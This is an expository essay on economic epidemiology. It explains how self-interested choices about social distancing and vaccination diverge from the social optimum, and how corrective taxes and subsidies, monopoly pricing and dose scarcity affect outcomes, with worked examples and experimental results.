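# Self-interest and the social optimum in epidemics, and how taxes and subsidies can align them

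## Epidemics as games: equilibrium, optimum and corrective taxes

Economic epidemiology is the study of how people's choices affect the spread of an infectious disease, and how the spread affects their choices. It combines the mathematical models that epidemiologists have used for about a century with game theory and public economics, which economists apply when one person's actions affect others. McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, traces the first game-theoretic analysis of precautions in an epidemic to a 1986 article by Fine and Clarkson, and describes two later waves of work by economists, one beginning with HIV in the 1990s and a much larger one beginning with COVID-19 in 2020.

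During an epidemic, a person deciding whether to go out weighs the pleasure of company against her own risk of falling ill. Staying in would also protect the people she would otherwise infect, and those they would infect in turn, but she has little reason to count them when she decides. Across a population, such decisions usually leave more infection than people would choose if they could decide together. A government can try to reduce this excess by ordering people to stay at home, taxing risky conduct or subsidising protective conduct.

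### The SIR model

Most of the theory starts from a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, with shares s, i and r that add up to 1. In its simplest form people meet at random and recovery brings lasting immunity. Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

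New infections arise at the rate βsi because each requires a susceptible person to meet an infectious one. The transmission rate β reflects both how often people meet and how readily the disease passes between them. Infectious people recover at the rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible and behaves normally. It equals β/γ. If an infectious person passes the disease on once every two days and stays infectious for five days, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2 and R0 is 2.5. As people become immune, each case infects only R0 × s others, where s is the share of the population still susceptible. The number of infectious people grows until R0 × s falls to 1, and then shrinks. At that peak, the share of people no longer susceptible is 1 − 1/R0, which is called the herd immunity threshold and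 is 60 percent in the example. McAdams points out that infections continue past the threshold at a falling rate, though some people are never infected. With an R0 of 2.5 and no change in behaviour, about 89 percent of the population would catch the disease before it died out.

In the plain SIR model, the transmission rate β is constant. Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, treats this model as a counterfactual rather than a forecast, because people will act to protect themselves even if the government does nothing. The epidemic becomes a game once β depends on people's choices and each person's best choice depends on what others do.

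### Equilibrium, optimum and the price of anarchy

A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour. For how much people go out, *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025) defines it as everyone having the same level of activity over time, when anyone who picked a different level would be worse off. There is reason to expect behaviour to drift towards this equilibrium, because it is rational for an individual to cut back when most people are more active than in equilibrium and to go out more when most are less active.

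The social optimum is the pattern of behaviour that gives the lowest total cost for the whole population. Economists find it by imagining a planner who chooses everyone's behaviour. Equilibrium and optimum differ because of externalities, which are costs or benefits to others that people do not take into account when they choose.

The usual measure of the distance between them is the price of anarchy:

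price of anarchy = total cost at the Nash equilibrium / total cost at the social optimum

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the ratio for users who share a computer network, and used the worst equilibrium when a game has several. A value of 1 means that self-interest leaves the population no worse off than the social optimum. The meaning of a higher value depends on which costs the ratio includes. *A game theory analysis of decentralized epidemic management with opinion dynamics* (2024) gives the example of a value of 2 when the only cost is the reproduction number. Decentralised decisions then double the reproduction number, and because cases multiply by that number in every round of infection, new cases are 32 times higher after five rounds than under the optimum.

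The textbook remedy is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. Its rate equals the marginal externality, the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, so whoever chooses the activity faces its full social cost. When an activity benefits others, a corrective subsidy equals the benefit they get from one more unit.

### How one person's conduct harms others

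A susceptible person who goes out may catch the disease and later pass it on. The resulting harm depends on the state of the epidemic. If each case currently infects 0.8 others, one extra infection leads on average to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or four further cases, before the chain dies out. The person at the start of the chain considers only her own illness when deciding whether to go out. When infections are growing, the number of cases she adds is harder to calculate, because many people further down the chain would have caught the disease from somebody else anyway.

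A person who is already infectious, perhaps without knowing it, does harm more directly, since going out adds to the risky meetings that other people have. Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2023), in *Static and dynamic inefficiencies in an optimizing model of epidemics*, call this a static externality because it operates within a single moment. They distinguish it from the dynamic externalities that arise when today's infections change how many people are infectious and susceptible tomorrow.

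Whether the static externality exists at all depends on how meetings come about. In Garibaldi and colleagues' model, a susceptible person with activity x, in a population with average activity x̄, becomes infected with probability

p = k × x × (m(x̄)/x̄) × i

where k is the chance that contact with an infectious person transmits the disease and m(x̄) is the number of contacts that an average person has. If contacts rise in proportion to activity, so that m(x̄) = x̄, the average cancels out and only the person's own activity matters. If contacts rise with the square of activity, p becomes k × x × x̄ × i, and everybody's outings raise everybody else's risk.

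Jarosch, Farboodi and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, argue for the squared version for COVID-19, because a trip to a park, a restaurant or the subway is riskier when more people are there. They think the proportional version may suit HIV better, because people seek out the contacts through which it spreads. The choice greatly affects the size of the externality. In Iwamoto's example of the squared case, if one person cuts her outings by a tenth, her contacts fall to 90 percent of their old level, but if everyone does so, contacts fall to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. At the margin, the social benefit of staying in is twice the private benefit.

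Gersovitz and Hammer (2004), in *The economic control of infectious diseases*, drew a related distinction between two externalities, which much of the later literature uses. The pure infection externality arises because people deciding how hard to avoid an infection, or how quickly to treat one, ignore the risk that they will infect others, who will infect others in turn. The pure prevention externality arises when a precaution directly changes other people's risk, whether or not it works for the person who takes it. Killing mosquitoes is the standard example. A household that sprays may still catch malaria, but its neighbours get fewer bites.

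The two externalities lead to different subsidies. For a person-to-person disease that people can catch repeatedly, Gersovitz and Hammer found that prevention and treatment should be subsidized at the same rate, because averting a case and curing one both reduce the number of infectious people. In their malaria model, bed nets should be subsidized more than preventive drugs, since a net also stops mosquitoes from picking up the parasite from an infected person. They confined the prevention externality to diseases with a carrier such as the mosquito, but a very similar effect arises in person-to-person diseases when contacts depend on both people's activity. An infectious person who stays at home spares others a risky contact, though it is too late to protect herself.

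### A worked example

Suppose that a fixed share of people are infectious and nobody knows who they are. Each person chooses a level of activity a between 0, which is total isolation, and 1, which is normal life. Staying in costs her (1 − a)²/2, so the first outings she gives up are cheap and the last ones are dear. Her expected loss from infection is 0.5 × a × ā, where ā is average activity. This is the squared form of contacts, and the figure 0.5 combines the share of infectious people, the chance of transmission and the harm that an infection does. Her total cost is

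C = (1 − a)²/2 + 0.5aā

In a large population, one person has a negligible effect on average activity ā, so she takes it as given. Reducing her own activity a slightly costs her 1 − a at the margin and saves her 0.5ā. Her best choice makes the two equal, so a = 1 − 0.5ā. In equilibrium everyone chooses the same activity, so a = ā = 2/3, and the cost per person is 0.278.

A planner changes everyone's activity together and so minimises (1 − a)²/2 + 0.5a². This doubles the marginal saving from less activity, from 0.5a to a, as in Iwamoto's calculation. The minimum is 0.25 per person, at a = 1/2. The price of anarchy is 0.278/0.25, or 1.11.

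| Pattern of behaviour | Activity | Loss from staying in | Loss from infection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal life | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Social optimum | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Total isolation | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Moving from normal life to the optimum would reduce the population's total loss by 0.25, and voluntary caution alone achieves 0.222 of that. Although the price of anarchy is only 1.11, infection losses are 78 percent higher in equilibrium than at the optimum. The total losses are close only because people in equilibrium lose less from staying in.

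A more dangerous disease does not always widen the gap either. If we replace 0.5 with h, the price of anarchy in this example is 1 + h/(2(1 + h)²). It peaks at 1.125 when h is 1, then falls back towards 1 as h grows, because people who face a grave danger stay at home for their own sake. Other cost functions would give different maximum values.

### Why the optimum does not last, and what the tax changes

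If everyone has agreed to keep activity at 1/2, each person's best response is to go out more, at a = 0.75, which lowers her cost from 0.25 to 0.219. The total harm she does to others exceeds her gain, but it is spread over so many people that none of them notices it. Everyone else has the same reason to break the agreement. If they all moved to 0.75, the cost would rise to 0.313 each. They would find this too risky and pull back to 0.625, then go out slightly more, and so on until they settled at 2/3. The more careful other people are, the less reason anyone has to be careful, a property of distancing games that McAdams describes as strategic substitutes.

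Suppose the government charges a tax of 0.25 per unit of activity. This is the marginal externality when average activity is 1/2, because one more unit of activity by one person raises everyone else's combined infection losses by 0.5ā. Each person then balances 1 − a against 0.5ā + 0.25, and when everyone acts alike the only solution is a = 1/2. Economists use the same rule for congested roads. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024), which studies very large numbers of users sharing a set of facilities, gives the tax as the load on a facility multiplied by the rate at which the cost per user rises with the load. In this example, that is 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25.

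The tax rate has to reflect the harm at the optimum, which a government must calculate, rather than the harm it can observe before the tax. The marginal externality at the untaxed equilibrium is 0.333. A tax at that rate would reduce activity to 0.444, so people would stay in more than is optimal.

With the tax at 0.25 and activity at 1/2, each person pays 0.125. The government returns the revenue in equal shares, also 0.125 each, so the cost per person is 0.25, exactly as at the optimum. The tax still discourages extra activity because a person's share of the revenue depends almost entirely on what others pay. If she raises her activity to 0.75, her tax bill goes up by 0.0625, but in a population of one million her share goes up by only a millionth of that. Her total cost rises from 0.25 to 0.281, so she no longer gains from the extra outings. Refunding each person's own tax would remove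 the incentive completely. The convention in tax design is to leave the tax and the equal shares out of the social cost, because they only move money between people.

A subsidy can reach the same result. The government could pay people 0.25 for each unit of activity they give up and raise the money with an equal levy on everyone. The two schemes are the same for identical households, but not for a restaurant or a concert hall. Iwamoto explains this with Coase's theorem, which holds that bargaining or payment can lead to an efficient outcome whoever holds the initial rights. If a business starts with the right to open during an epidemic, the state compensates it for closing; otherwise, the state fines it for opening. Either payment can give an efficient result if the amount is right and transactions cost nothing, but the two leave the owner with very different incomes.

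### What the example assumes

The example treats people as identical, but a single tax rate still works if they differ only in how badly an infection would hurt them. They will choose different levels of activity, but an outing by any of them exposes the rest equally. A single rate fails when some people expose others far more than the rest do. McAdams describes a 1999 outbreak of bacterial pneumonia in an American psychiatric facility, where patients stayed in their own wards and caregivers who worked in several wards carried the infection between them, so an hour of a caregiver's activity did more harm than an hour of a patient's.

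People in the example also have full information, meaning that they know how common the infection is, how risky a meeting is and what everyone else will do. This assumption is much stronger when behaviour changes over the course of an epidemic, since people must then also know the epidemic's future path and adjust to it at once. Many models still make it. McAdams contrasts them with models in which people follow rules of thumb, and thinks that the latter may predict better if real people are not such sophisticated reasoners. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) lists incomplete rationality among the field's open problems.

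A third simplification is that people are purely self-interested. Jarosch and colleagues show that perfect altruism closes the gap between equilibrium and optimum. Partial altruism narrows it. If everyone in the example gave other people's losses half the weight of their own, equilibrium activity would be 0.57 instead of 0.67. How far people behave like this is uncertain. *The Economics of Infectious Diseases*, a review of empirical work, reports that healthy people's demand for prevention responds to their risk of infection, but that the evidence on precautions by infected people is conflicting.

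The example leaves out any benefit that one person's activity brings to others, although people mostly go out to be with other people. If company were worth 0.5 × a × ā to each person, this benefit would exactly cancel the infection externality and the right tax would be zero. If it were worth more, the government should subsidise going out. Equilibrium and optimum can also coincide because of timing. Olson and Reluga (2026), in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, solved a special case without recovery in which self-interested people wait and then lock down completely, which is also the best public policy. Equilibrium and optimum usually differ, but researchers need to show this for each model.

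The last assumption is that taxation costs nothing. In the example, a perfect correction saves each person 0.028 but requires the government to collect and pay out 0.125. Losing more than about 22 percent of that money would cancel the whole gain.

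## Voluntary vaccination and the subsidy it needs

Vaccination is easier to model than staying at home because it is usually a single yes-or-no decision whose effect lasts for years. The standard game comes from *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004), which studies parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against a disease such as measles or pertussis (whooping cough). If enough other people are immune, even a slight risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of infection, so self-interest may prevent the disease from ever disappearing. *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003) had already examined a similar conflict in American proposals for voluntary mass vaccination against a bioterrorist attack.

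### The vaccination game

Suppose an infection causes a person a loss of 1 and vaccination causes a loss of r, where r is between 0 and 1 and includes the price, time, pain and any side effects. (In this section r means this loss, not the share of recovered people.) The vaccine works perfectly, and parents can choose it only at birth. Coverage, p, is the share of newborns who are vaccinated. The disease is endemic, which means that births keep supplying susceptible people and it never dies out. Infections settle at a constant level, where each case infects one other person on average.

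This steady state determines how risky it is to go unvaccinated. If each case infects one other, then R0 × s = 1, so the susceptible share of the population is 1/R0. People leave the susceptible group by catching the disease or by dying of something else, and the death rate is the same in every group. It follows that a share 1/R0 of each generation goes through life with neither the vaccine nor the disease. Since a share 1 − p starts out unvaccinated, the chance that an unvaccinated person escapes is 1/(R0(1 − p)), and

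infection risk = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

*Simple economics of vaccination* (Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas, 2024) gives the full derivation. The risk falls as coverage, p, rises, slowly at first and then steeply, and reaches zero at the herd immunity threshold, p = 1 − 1/R0.

In equilibrium the last person to vaccinate must be indifferent, so the infection risk equals r. Solving for p gives

equilibrium coverage = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

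If r is above 1 − 1/R0, the infection risk when nobody vaccinates, coverage is zero. Otherwise some people vaccinate, but coverage stays below the threshold whenever r is positive. At the threshold an unvaccinated person has no risk of infection, so nobody would accept even a small cost to get vaccinated.

Here are the results for a vaccination cost of 0.2:

| | R0 = 2 | R0 = 5 | R0 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
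| Infected over a lifetime, no vaccine | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Equilibrium coverage | 37.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Herd immunity threshold | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Infected over a lifetime, in equilibrium | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average cost in equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average cost at the social optimum | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Price of anarchy | 2 | 1.25 | 1.11 |

These are calculations from the model and not measurements of any real disease. The average cost in equilibrium is always 0.2 because vaccinated people pay 0.2 and unvaccinated people face a 20 percent chance of losing 1. At the optimum, coverage is exactly at the threshold, so a share 1 − 1/R0 of people pay r and nobody falls ill. Dividing one cost by the other gives

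price of anarchy = r / (r(1 − 1/R0)) = R0/(R0 − 1)

The vaccination cost cancels out of the ratio, provided it is low enough for some people to vaccinate, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much is at stake. A vaccine that costs a fifth as much as the disease is an extreme case, chosen here to make the gap visible. *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate for COVID-19 in which a vaccine course costs about 0.00002 of the harm it prevents. With r that low and an R0 of 2, voluntary coverage would fall short of the threshold by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The price of anarchy would still be 2, but both of the costs it compares would be trivial.

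The table also shows, oddly, that the more infectious disease infects fewer people. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues describe this as a version of the Peltzman effect, named after an economist who argued in 1975 that people adjust their precautions when risk changes. Here the adjustment more than offsets the higher infectiousness. Infection risk for the unvaccinated has to end up at 0.2 whatever the disease, and with a higher R0, more people must be vaccinated to bring it down to that level, which leaves fewer people exposed to that risk.

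Parents respond to the cost they perceive, which can jump when a rumour or a bad news story makes a vaccine look dangerous. Bauch and Earn concluded that vaccine scares tend to cause larger falls in uptake for diseases with a high R0, such as measles and pertussis. In the formula, this is true of a scare severe enough to stop vaccination altogether. If perceived cost rose from 0.2 to 0.95, coverage would fall from 37.5 percent to zero at an R0 of 2, and from 87.5 percent to zero at an R0 of 10. A milder scare that raised perceived cost from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce coverage more at the lower R0, by 21 percentage points compared with 4 at an R0 of 10.

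They also found that coverage is relatively hard to restore after a scare, even once people think the vaccine is much safer. One possible reason is that some versions of the game have several equilibria. *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (2024) shows that a general version of the game always has an equilibrium and can have more than one, alternating between stable and unstable. If a scare moves coverage from a high stable level to a low one, coverage might stay there after the fear has passed.

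### Why a partial subsidy falls short

Below the threshold, each extra vaccination prevents exactly one infection. The share of a generation that is neither vaccinated nor infected is fixed at 1/R0, so one more vaccinated child means one fewer infected child, though not necessarily the same child. Each vaccination therefore has a social benefit of 1 and a cost of r, and vaccinating more children is worthwhile until the disease disappears. After that, another vaccination still has a cost of r but prevents no infections.

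Suppose the government pays a subsidy of 0.1 to everyone who vaccinates, which halves the cost to 0.1. With an R0 of 2, coverage rises from 37.5 to 44.4 percent, where the infection risk is also 0.1. It rises no further because the subsidy has made the disease rarer and the vaccine less useful. Only a subsidy of 0.2, the full cost r, brings coverage to 50 percent. At that level vaccination has no private benefit, so people will accept the vaccine only if it costs them nothing. Paying more than 0.2 would be a mistake, because everyone would then want the vaccine.

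Geoffard and Philipson's 1997 article on disease eradication centres on this feedback. According to the summary in Sadique's *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility* (2006), they argue that price subsidies are less effective than hoped because demand depends on prevalence as well as price, so a subsidy that reduces prevalence also weakens demand. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues prove a general form of the result for endemic diseases. If a vaccine is sold and the disease disappears in the long run, the vaccine's price to consumers must have been zero, with or without subsidies and however many firms compete.

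Partial subsidies can still be useful. Sadique, drawing on Gersovitz and Hammer, replies that governments intervene to make people better off, and that eradication may cost more than it is worth. In the example, the half subsidy cuts lifetime infections from 12.5 to 5.6 percent and the average cost from 0.2 to 0.144, which is more than half the possible gain.

The case for stopping short is stronger if public money is expensive to raise, because the full subsidy goes to everyone who vaccinates, including the many who would have done so anyway. With an R0 of 2, the government pays out 0.1 per member of the population for a gain of 0.1, but with an R0 of 10 it pays out 0.18 for a gain of 0.02. In the second case, if raising and distributing the money wasted more than about 11 percent of it, the full subsidy would leave people worse off than no subsidy. Most models in this literature set this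 loss, which economists call the cost of public funds, to zero.

Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas compare payments with information campaigns, which lower the perceived cost of vaccination, and with restrictions such as vaccine passports, which make it less pleasant to be unvaccinated. Of the three, only payments are certain to achieve herd immunity when used alone. A government that can combine policies should use only a campaign if campaigns are effective enough, and otherwise add payments. A campaign reaches the whole population at once, whereas each payment benefits one person.

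Their best combination includes no restrictions, which they note differs from what many governments do. A policy that aims for herd immunity intentionally leaves some people unvaccinated, and a passport rule burdens them without any benefit once the disease has gone. A fine would be less wasteful because the government could return the revenue.

### Compulsion, and a market that needs no help

A government could also require vaccination. In the worked example, vaccinating everyone costs 0.2 per person, the same cost people bear when the government does nothing. Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator explained why in 1991, in a paper that *The Economics of Vaccination* (Chen and Toxvaerd, 2014) calls the first formal treatment in mainstream economics. If the vaccine works perfectly, people who would vaccinate anyway are already safe and gain nothing when others are forced to do the same. Those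 who are forced would have preferred to risk infection. Requiring everyone to vaccinate therefore helps nobody, even though too few people vaccinate when they are free to choose.

Taxes and subsidies can do better than either, because they can raise coverage to the threshold without exceeding it. When people differ, those who find vaccination most burdensome will turn the payment down, and they are the ones who should remain unvaccinated. The argument against compulsion is weaker for real vaccines because they sometimes fail, so vaccinated people also benefit from other people's vaccination. People who cannot safely be vaccinated benefit too.

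Requiring only part of the population to vaccinate may not raise total coverage. Suppose R0 is 2, the vaccination cost is 0.2, and the law covers 30 percent of newborns. Total coverage would still be 37.5 percent, because the parents of the other 70 percent would need to vaccinate only about one child in nine to bring the risk down to 0.2. Sadique gives this crowding out as a possible reason why vaccination rates among American pre-school children were relatively low when schools required vaccination later.

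In 1997, Francis described a market for vaccines in which people's own choices are socially optimal, so the right subsidy is zero. His main assumptions are that people are identical, the vaccine is perfect, anyone can get it at any time over an infinite future, and infected people never recover. Without recovery, prevalence can only rise. Each person weighs the interest she would save by paying for the vaccine later against the risk of infection in the meantime, and gets vaccinated once prevalence reaches a critical level. Other people's plans don't affect her decision. Because people are identical, they all get vaccinated at the same moment, so nobody is left unprotected who could have benefited from someone else's earlier vaccination.

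Chen and Toxvaerd used a population of three people, one of them infected at the start, to test how much this result depends on its assumptions. They found five changes that can each make the market inefficient: recovery from infection, imperfect vaccines, differences between people, inflexible timing and a finite horizon. Differences between people matter because those with a lower critical level vaccinate first and protect the rest without being paid for it. The other four changes make people's decisions depend on one another. If infected people recover, for example, prevalence may fall when others vaccinate, so a person may do better to wait. Bauch and Earn's game is well outside Francis's special case because it includes recovery and gives people a single chance to vaccinate. Most childhood diseases are outside it too, but his result shows that people don't necessarily vaccinate too little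 just because a disease is contagious.

### Which diseases call for the largest subsidy

A vaccine also needs no corrective subsidy if it protects only the person who receives it. Tetanus, an example in Althouse, Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2010), does not spread from person to person, so vaccinating against it creates no externality to correct. Measles vaccination, another of their examples, also protects other people. Medicines can have a negative externality. Antibiotics for ear infections, which they also discuss, encourage resistant bacteria, and this is a reason to tax these drugs.

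Goodkin-Gold and colleagues found that the externality is greatest for diseases that are barely able to persist, not for the most infectious ones, as one might expect. They use the same steady state as Bauch and Earn, but add firms that sell the vaccine and assume that the vaccine fails in some people. As before, one successful vaccination prevents one infection. The chance that this infection would have been the vaccinated person's own is her infection risk, and the rest of the benefit goes to others. If nobody else has the vaccine and R0 is 1.1, her risk is 9 percent, so others receive 91 percent of the benefit. Their share falls to 10 percent if R0 is 10, because her own risk is then 90 percent. Someone who declines the vaccine against a very infectious disease mostly harms herself, since the people around her would probably have caught it from someone else. When R0 is below 1, there is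 no externality because the disease dies out without vaccination.

Once R0 is high enough for some people to buy the vaccine, their purchases hold the infection risk at the level that just justifies the price. With a perfect vaccine that costs 0.2, the externality then stays at 0.8 however infectious the disease is. The externality falls again as R0 rises only if the vaccine is imperfect. Suppose a vaccine works in 80 percent of people and R0 is 16. Even if everyone else is vaccinated, the vaccine fails in enough of them to keep the disease circulating. An unvaccinated person then faces a 69 percent risk of infection, so she will buy the vaccine for her own sake.

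When competing firms sell the vaccine at cost, the government should therefore pay the full cost for any disease with an R0 between 1 and 1/(1 − efficacy). Above that range, eradication is impossible, and the aim is to vaccinate everyone at the lowest public expense. The subsidy shrinks to zero as R0 rises and people become willing to pay for the vaccine themselves. For the vaccine that works in 80 percent of people, the full subsidy applies up to an R0 of 5. If the vaccine costs a fifth of the harm it is expected to prevent, the subsidy reaches zero at an R0 of 6.25.

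For the main childhood vaccines, however, the decline matters little in practice. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues cite an efficacy of 97 percent for the measles vaccine, and by their formula the full subsidy would apply up to an R0 of 33, well above their estimates of 16 to 18 for measles. Under the model, vaccines this effective should be free, and the reduced subsidy is relevant mainly to less effective ones.

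In an earlier working paper, *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Endemic and Epidemic Diseases*, Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2020) compare diseases with the same total burden and conclude that the rarer and more serious ones are the best candidates for subsidies. People have little private reason to guard against a rare disease, even a serious one. The same reasoning applies to other forms of prevention, such as male circumcision, which lowers the risk of HIV infection. By their rough calculation, its benefit to others could justify a subsidy of more than $1,000 in developing countries. The programmes that researchers had studied paid men at most $15 beyond the cost of the procedure.

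In *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases*, Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022) model one rapid vaccination campaign in the middle of an epidemic, with COVID-19 in mind. The externality is again largest for moderately infectious diseases, but a perfect vaccine no longer has to be free for everyone to take it. People who caught the disease before the campaign are still infectious, so the last unvaccinated person faces some risk even when everybody else is immune. If the vaccine is cheap enough and the disease infectious enough, every susceptible person will buy it. The model is meant to establish principles, not to set a subsidy for a particular country, and it leaves out social distancing, which would slow the epidemic. Bethune and Korinek, among other economists, have tried to estimate the externality in dollars.

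### When one firm controls the vaccine

So far the vaccine has sold at cost. A single seller with a patent will charge more, and this causes a second problem on top of free riding. Such a seller has no interest in ending the disease, because the fear of infection is what people pay to avoid. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues illustrate the effect for an endemic disease from which people do not recover, with a perfect vaccine that costs almost nothing to make:

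| | SARS (R0 = 1.1) | HIV (R0 = 4) | Measles (R0 = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price, as a share of the harm from infection | under 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of people who buy | under 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Long-run prevalence | about 4% | 25% | about 19% |
| Subsidy per course needed for eradication, as a multiple of the harm | 0.1 | 3 | 15 |

The measles column is the most artificial, since people recover from measles. In the HIV column, where the vaccine is hypothetical, half of the population would buy the vaccine and half of the rest would become infected. This is much better than the 75 percent prevalence the model gives without a vaccine, but under competition the disease would disappear with practically no subsidy.

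The subsidy for each course of measles vaccine has to be fifteen times the harm of an infection because, near the threshold, a few extra courses greatly reduce everyone's risk and so the price the firm can charge. With an R0 of 16, the threshold is 93.75 percent coverage. If coverage is one percentage point lower, an unvaccinated person has a 14 percent risk of infection, and the firm can charge 14 percent of the harm. To reach the last 1 percent of people needed to meet the threshold, the firm would have to give up this price on all its other sales. The loss is about 13 times the harm of an infection per extra course, and it rises to 15 times for the very last. A government that relies on a subsidy per course has to pay this amount on every course the firm sells.

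Goodkin-Gold and colleagues consider subsidies this large impractical, especially because their calculations ignore the cost of public funds. They suggest that the government instead buy the quantity it needs at a negotiated total price and distribute the vaccine itself. The firm then receives a fixed sum and has no reason to hold back the last doses. Market power also affects which products firms develop. A drug that relieves symptoms without reducing transmission leaves the disease in circulation, so nobody can free ride on other people's purchases. In the model, a monopolist always earns at least as much from such a drug as from an equally effective vaccine, even when the vaccine would benefit society more.

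### Scarce doses and the policy trap

A subsidy raises coverage only if there are doses for the extra people who want them. During a shortage it only changes who gets the vaccine, and how much that matters depends on how people differ. *Optimal Subsidies for Prevention of Infectious Disease* (Kremer, Williams and colleagues, 2020) argues that governments would gain a great deal by setting different subsidies for groups among whom a disease spreads at different rates. *Policy Trap and Optimal Subsidization Policy under Limited Supply of Vaccines* (Yi and Marathe, 2013) shows that a single subsidy for everyone can increase infection.

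In the model, people are linked in a scale-free network, where most have a few contacts and a small number have very many. People can catch the disease repeatedly unless they have had the vaccine, which gives lifelong protection. Before the outbreak starts, everyone decides whether to seek a dose. There are fewer doses than people who want one, so the doses go to whoever comes first. People with more contacts are more likely to want the vaccine because they know they are more exposed. They are also less sensitive to its price.

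When vaccine doses are scarce, a subsidy can shift them away from the people with the most contacts. Suppose there are 100 people with many contacts, 900 with few, and 60 doses. At full price, 80 of the first group and 90 of the second want the vaccine, and the well-connected people get 28 doses on average. A subsidy raises demand to 90 and 270. The well-connected are now only a quarter of those who want the vaccine, so they get 15 doses on average. The total is still 60, but nearly half of the doses that would have gone to the people most likely to spread the disease now go to people with few contacts.

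Yi and Marathe call this outcome a policy trap. In their numerical examples, lowering the price always raised prevalence, and infections rose even among people with few contacts, who received more of the vaccine. The best policy would be to subsidise only those with the most contacts. Governments cannot observe the number of contacts directly and would have to use a substitute such as age or occupation. A subsidy targeted this way reduced prevalence only if the substitute was closely enough correlated with the number of contacts, and with a poor substitute it was worse than no subsidy. In networks where highly connected people were more common, even a perfect substitute made almost no difference, because there were too few doses to cover enough of them.

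The trap depends heavily on an assumption about demand. Yi and Marathe chose a formula in which well-connected people want the vaccine more and care less about its price, rather than estimating one from data. If price or inconvenience deterred well-connected people more than others, a subsidy would draw doses towards them. The model also allows rationing only by price and speed. A health service that gives the first doses to hospital staff can make the vaccine free without causing a rush in which those staff miss out. The trap also exists only while doses are scarce, because with enough doses the government can set a price low enough to eliminate the disease.

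Goodkin-Gold and colleagues show that a small supply of vaccine should go to a single region when each case currently infects more than two others, meaning that R0 multiplied by the susceptible share is above 2. The working paper compares such an epidemic to a forest fire in hot, dry and windy weather, which a little water does almost nothing to slow.

Suppose two identical regions have no travel between them, the disease has an R0 of 3, and there are enough doses at the start of the epidemic for 60 percent of one region. In the standard SIR model, if each region gets half of the doses, about 58 percent of people in both eventually catch the disease. If one region gets all of them, 13 percent of people there are infected and 94 percent in the other, an average of 53 percent. Concentrating the doses prevents more infections, but few governments could defend this to the region that received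 none.

### Vaccination games in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people respond to one another as these models assume. Ibuka and colleagues (2014) had volunteers play a computer game about influenza and found that they were less likely to vaccinate after a round when many others in their group had done so, which is consistent with free riding. In their experiment in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) used Bauch and Earn's formula to set the infection risk in the payoffs.

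They recruited 384 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In each of 20 rounds, the computer put the students into new groups of eight, and each decided independently whether to buy protection. The instructions described a village where people could turn from green to red, and a shield that prevented it, without mentioning vaccines. Everyone started a round with 80 units of experimental money, and the shield cost 5. A student without a shield faced a risk that depended on how many of the other seven had bought one. With an R0 of 2, for example, the risk was 50 percent if none of them had, 20 percent if three had, and zero if at least four had. The students received real money for one round chosen at random, and earned about $14 on average.

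The four versions of the game differed in R0 and in the loss from turning red. Lim and Zhang compared the results with an equilibrium in which everyone buys the shield with the same probability. The other equilibria require identical people to split exactly into buyers and free riders, with no way to agree on who buys.

| R0 | Loss from infection | Shields needed for herd immunity | Average shields, predicted | Average shields, observed | Herd immunity, predicted | Herd immunity, observed |
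|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 68% | 79% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 6 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 95% | 67% |

As expected, the students bought more shields when infection was more costly and when the disease was more infectious. When an infection cost only 8, the shield was never worth its price to a self-interested player, yet students bought it 24 percent of the time. Lim and Zhang point out that people also contribute more than self-interested players would in many other public goods experiments.

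The last row is the most important for policy. An infected student would have lost everything she had, and groups averaged 5.9 shields, almost exactly the 6 they needed. Lim and Zhang infer that voluntary vaccination can come close to eliminating any disease if the private benefit is large enough, and that compulsion is then unnecessary. This agrees with the formula for equilibrium coverage, which approaches the threshold as r approaches zero. But a third of the groups fell short, because eight people who choose separately will sometimes end up with too few shields and sometimes with more than they need. Chance variation matters much less in a city of a million people, where coverage would settle close to its expected value. For these payoffs, that value is 73 percent, against a threshold of 75 percent.

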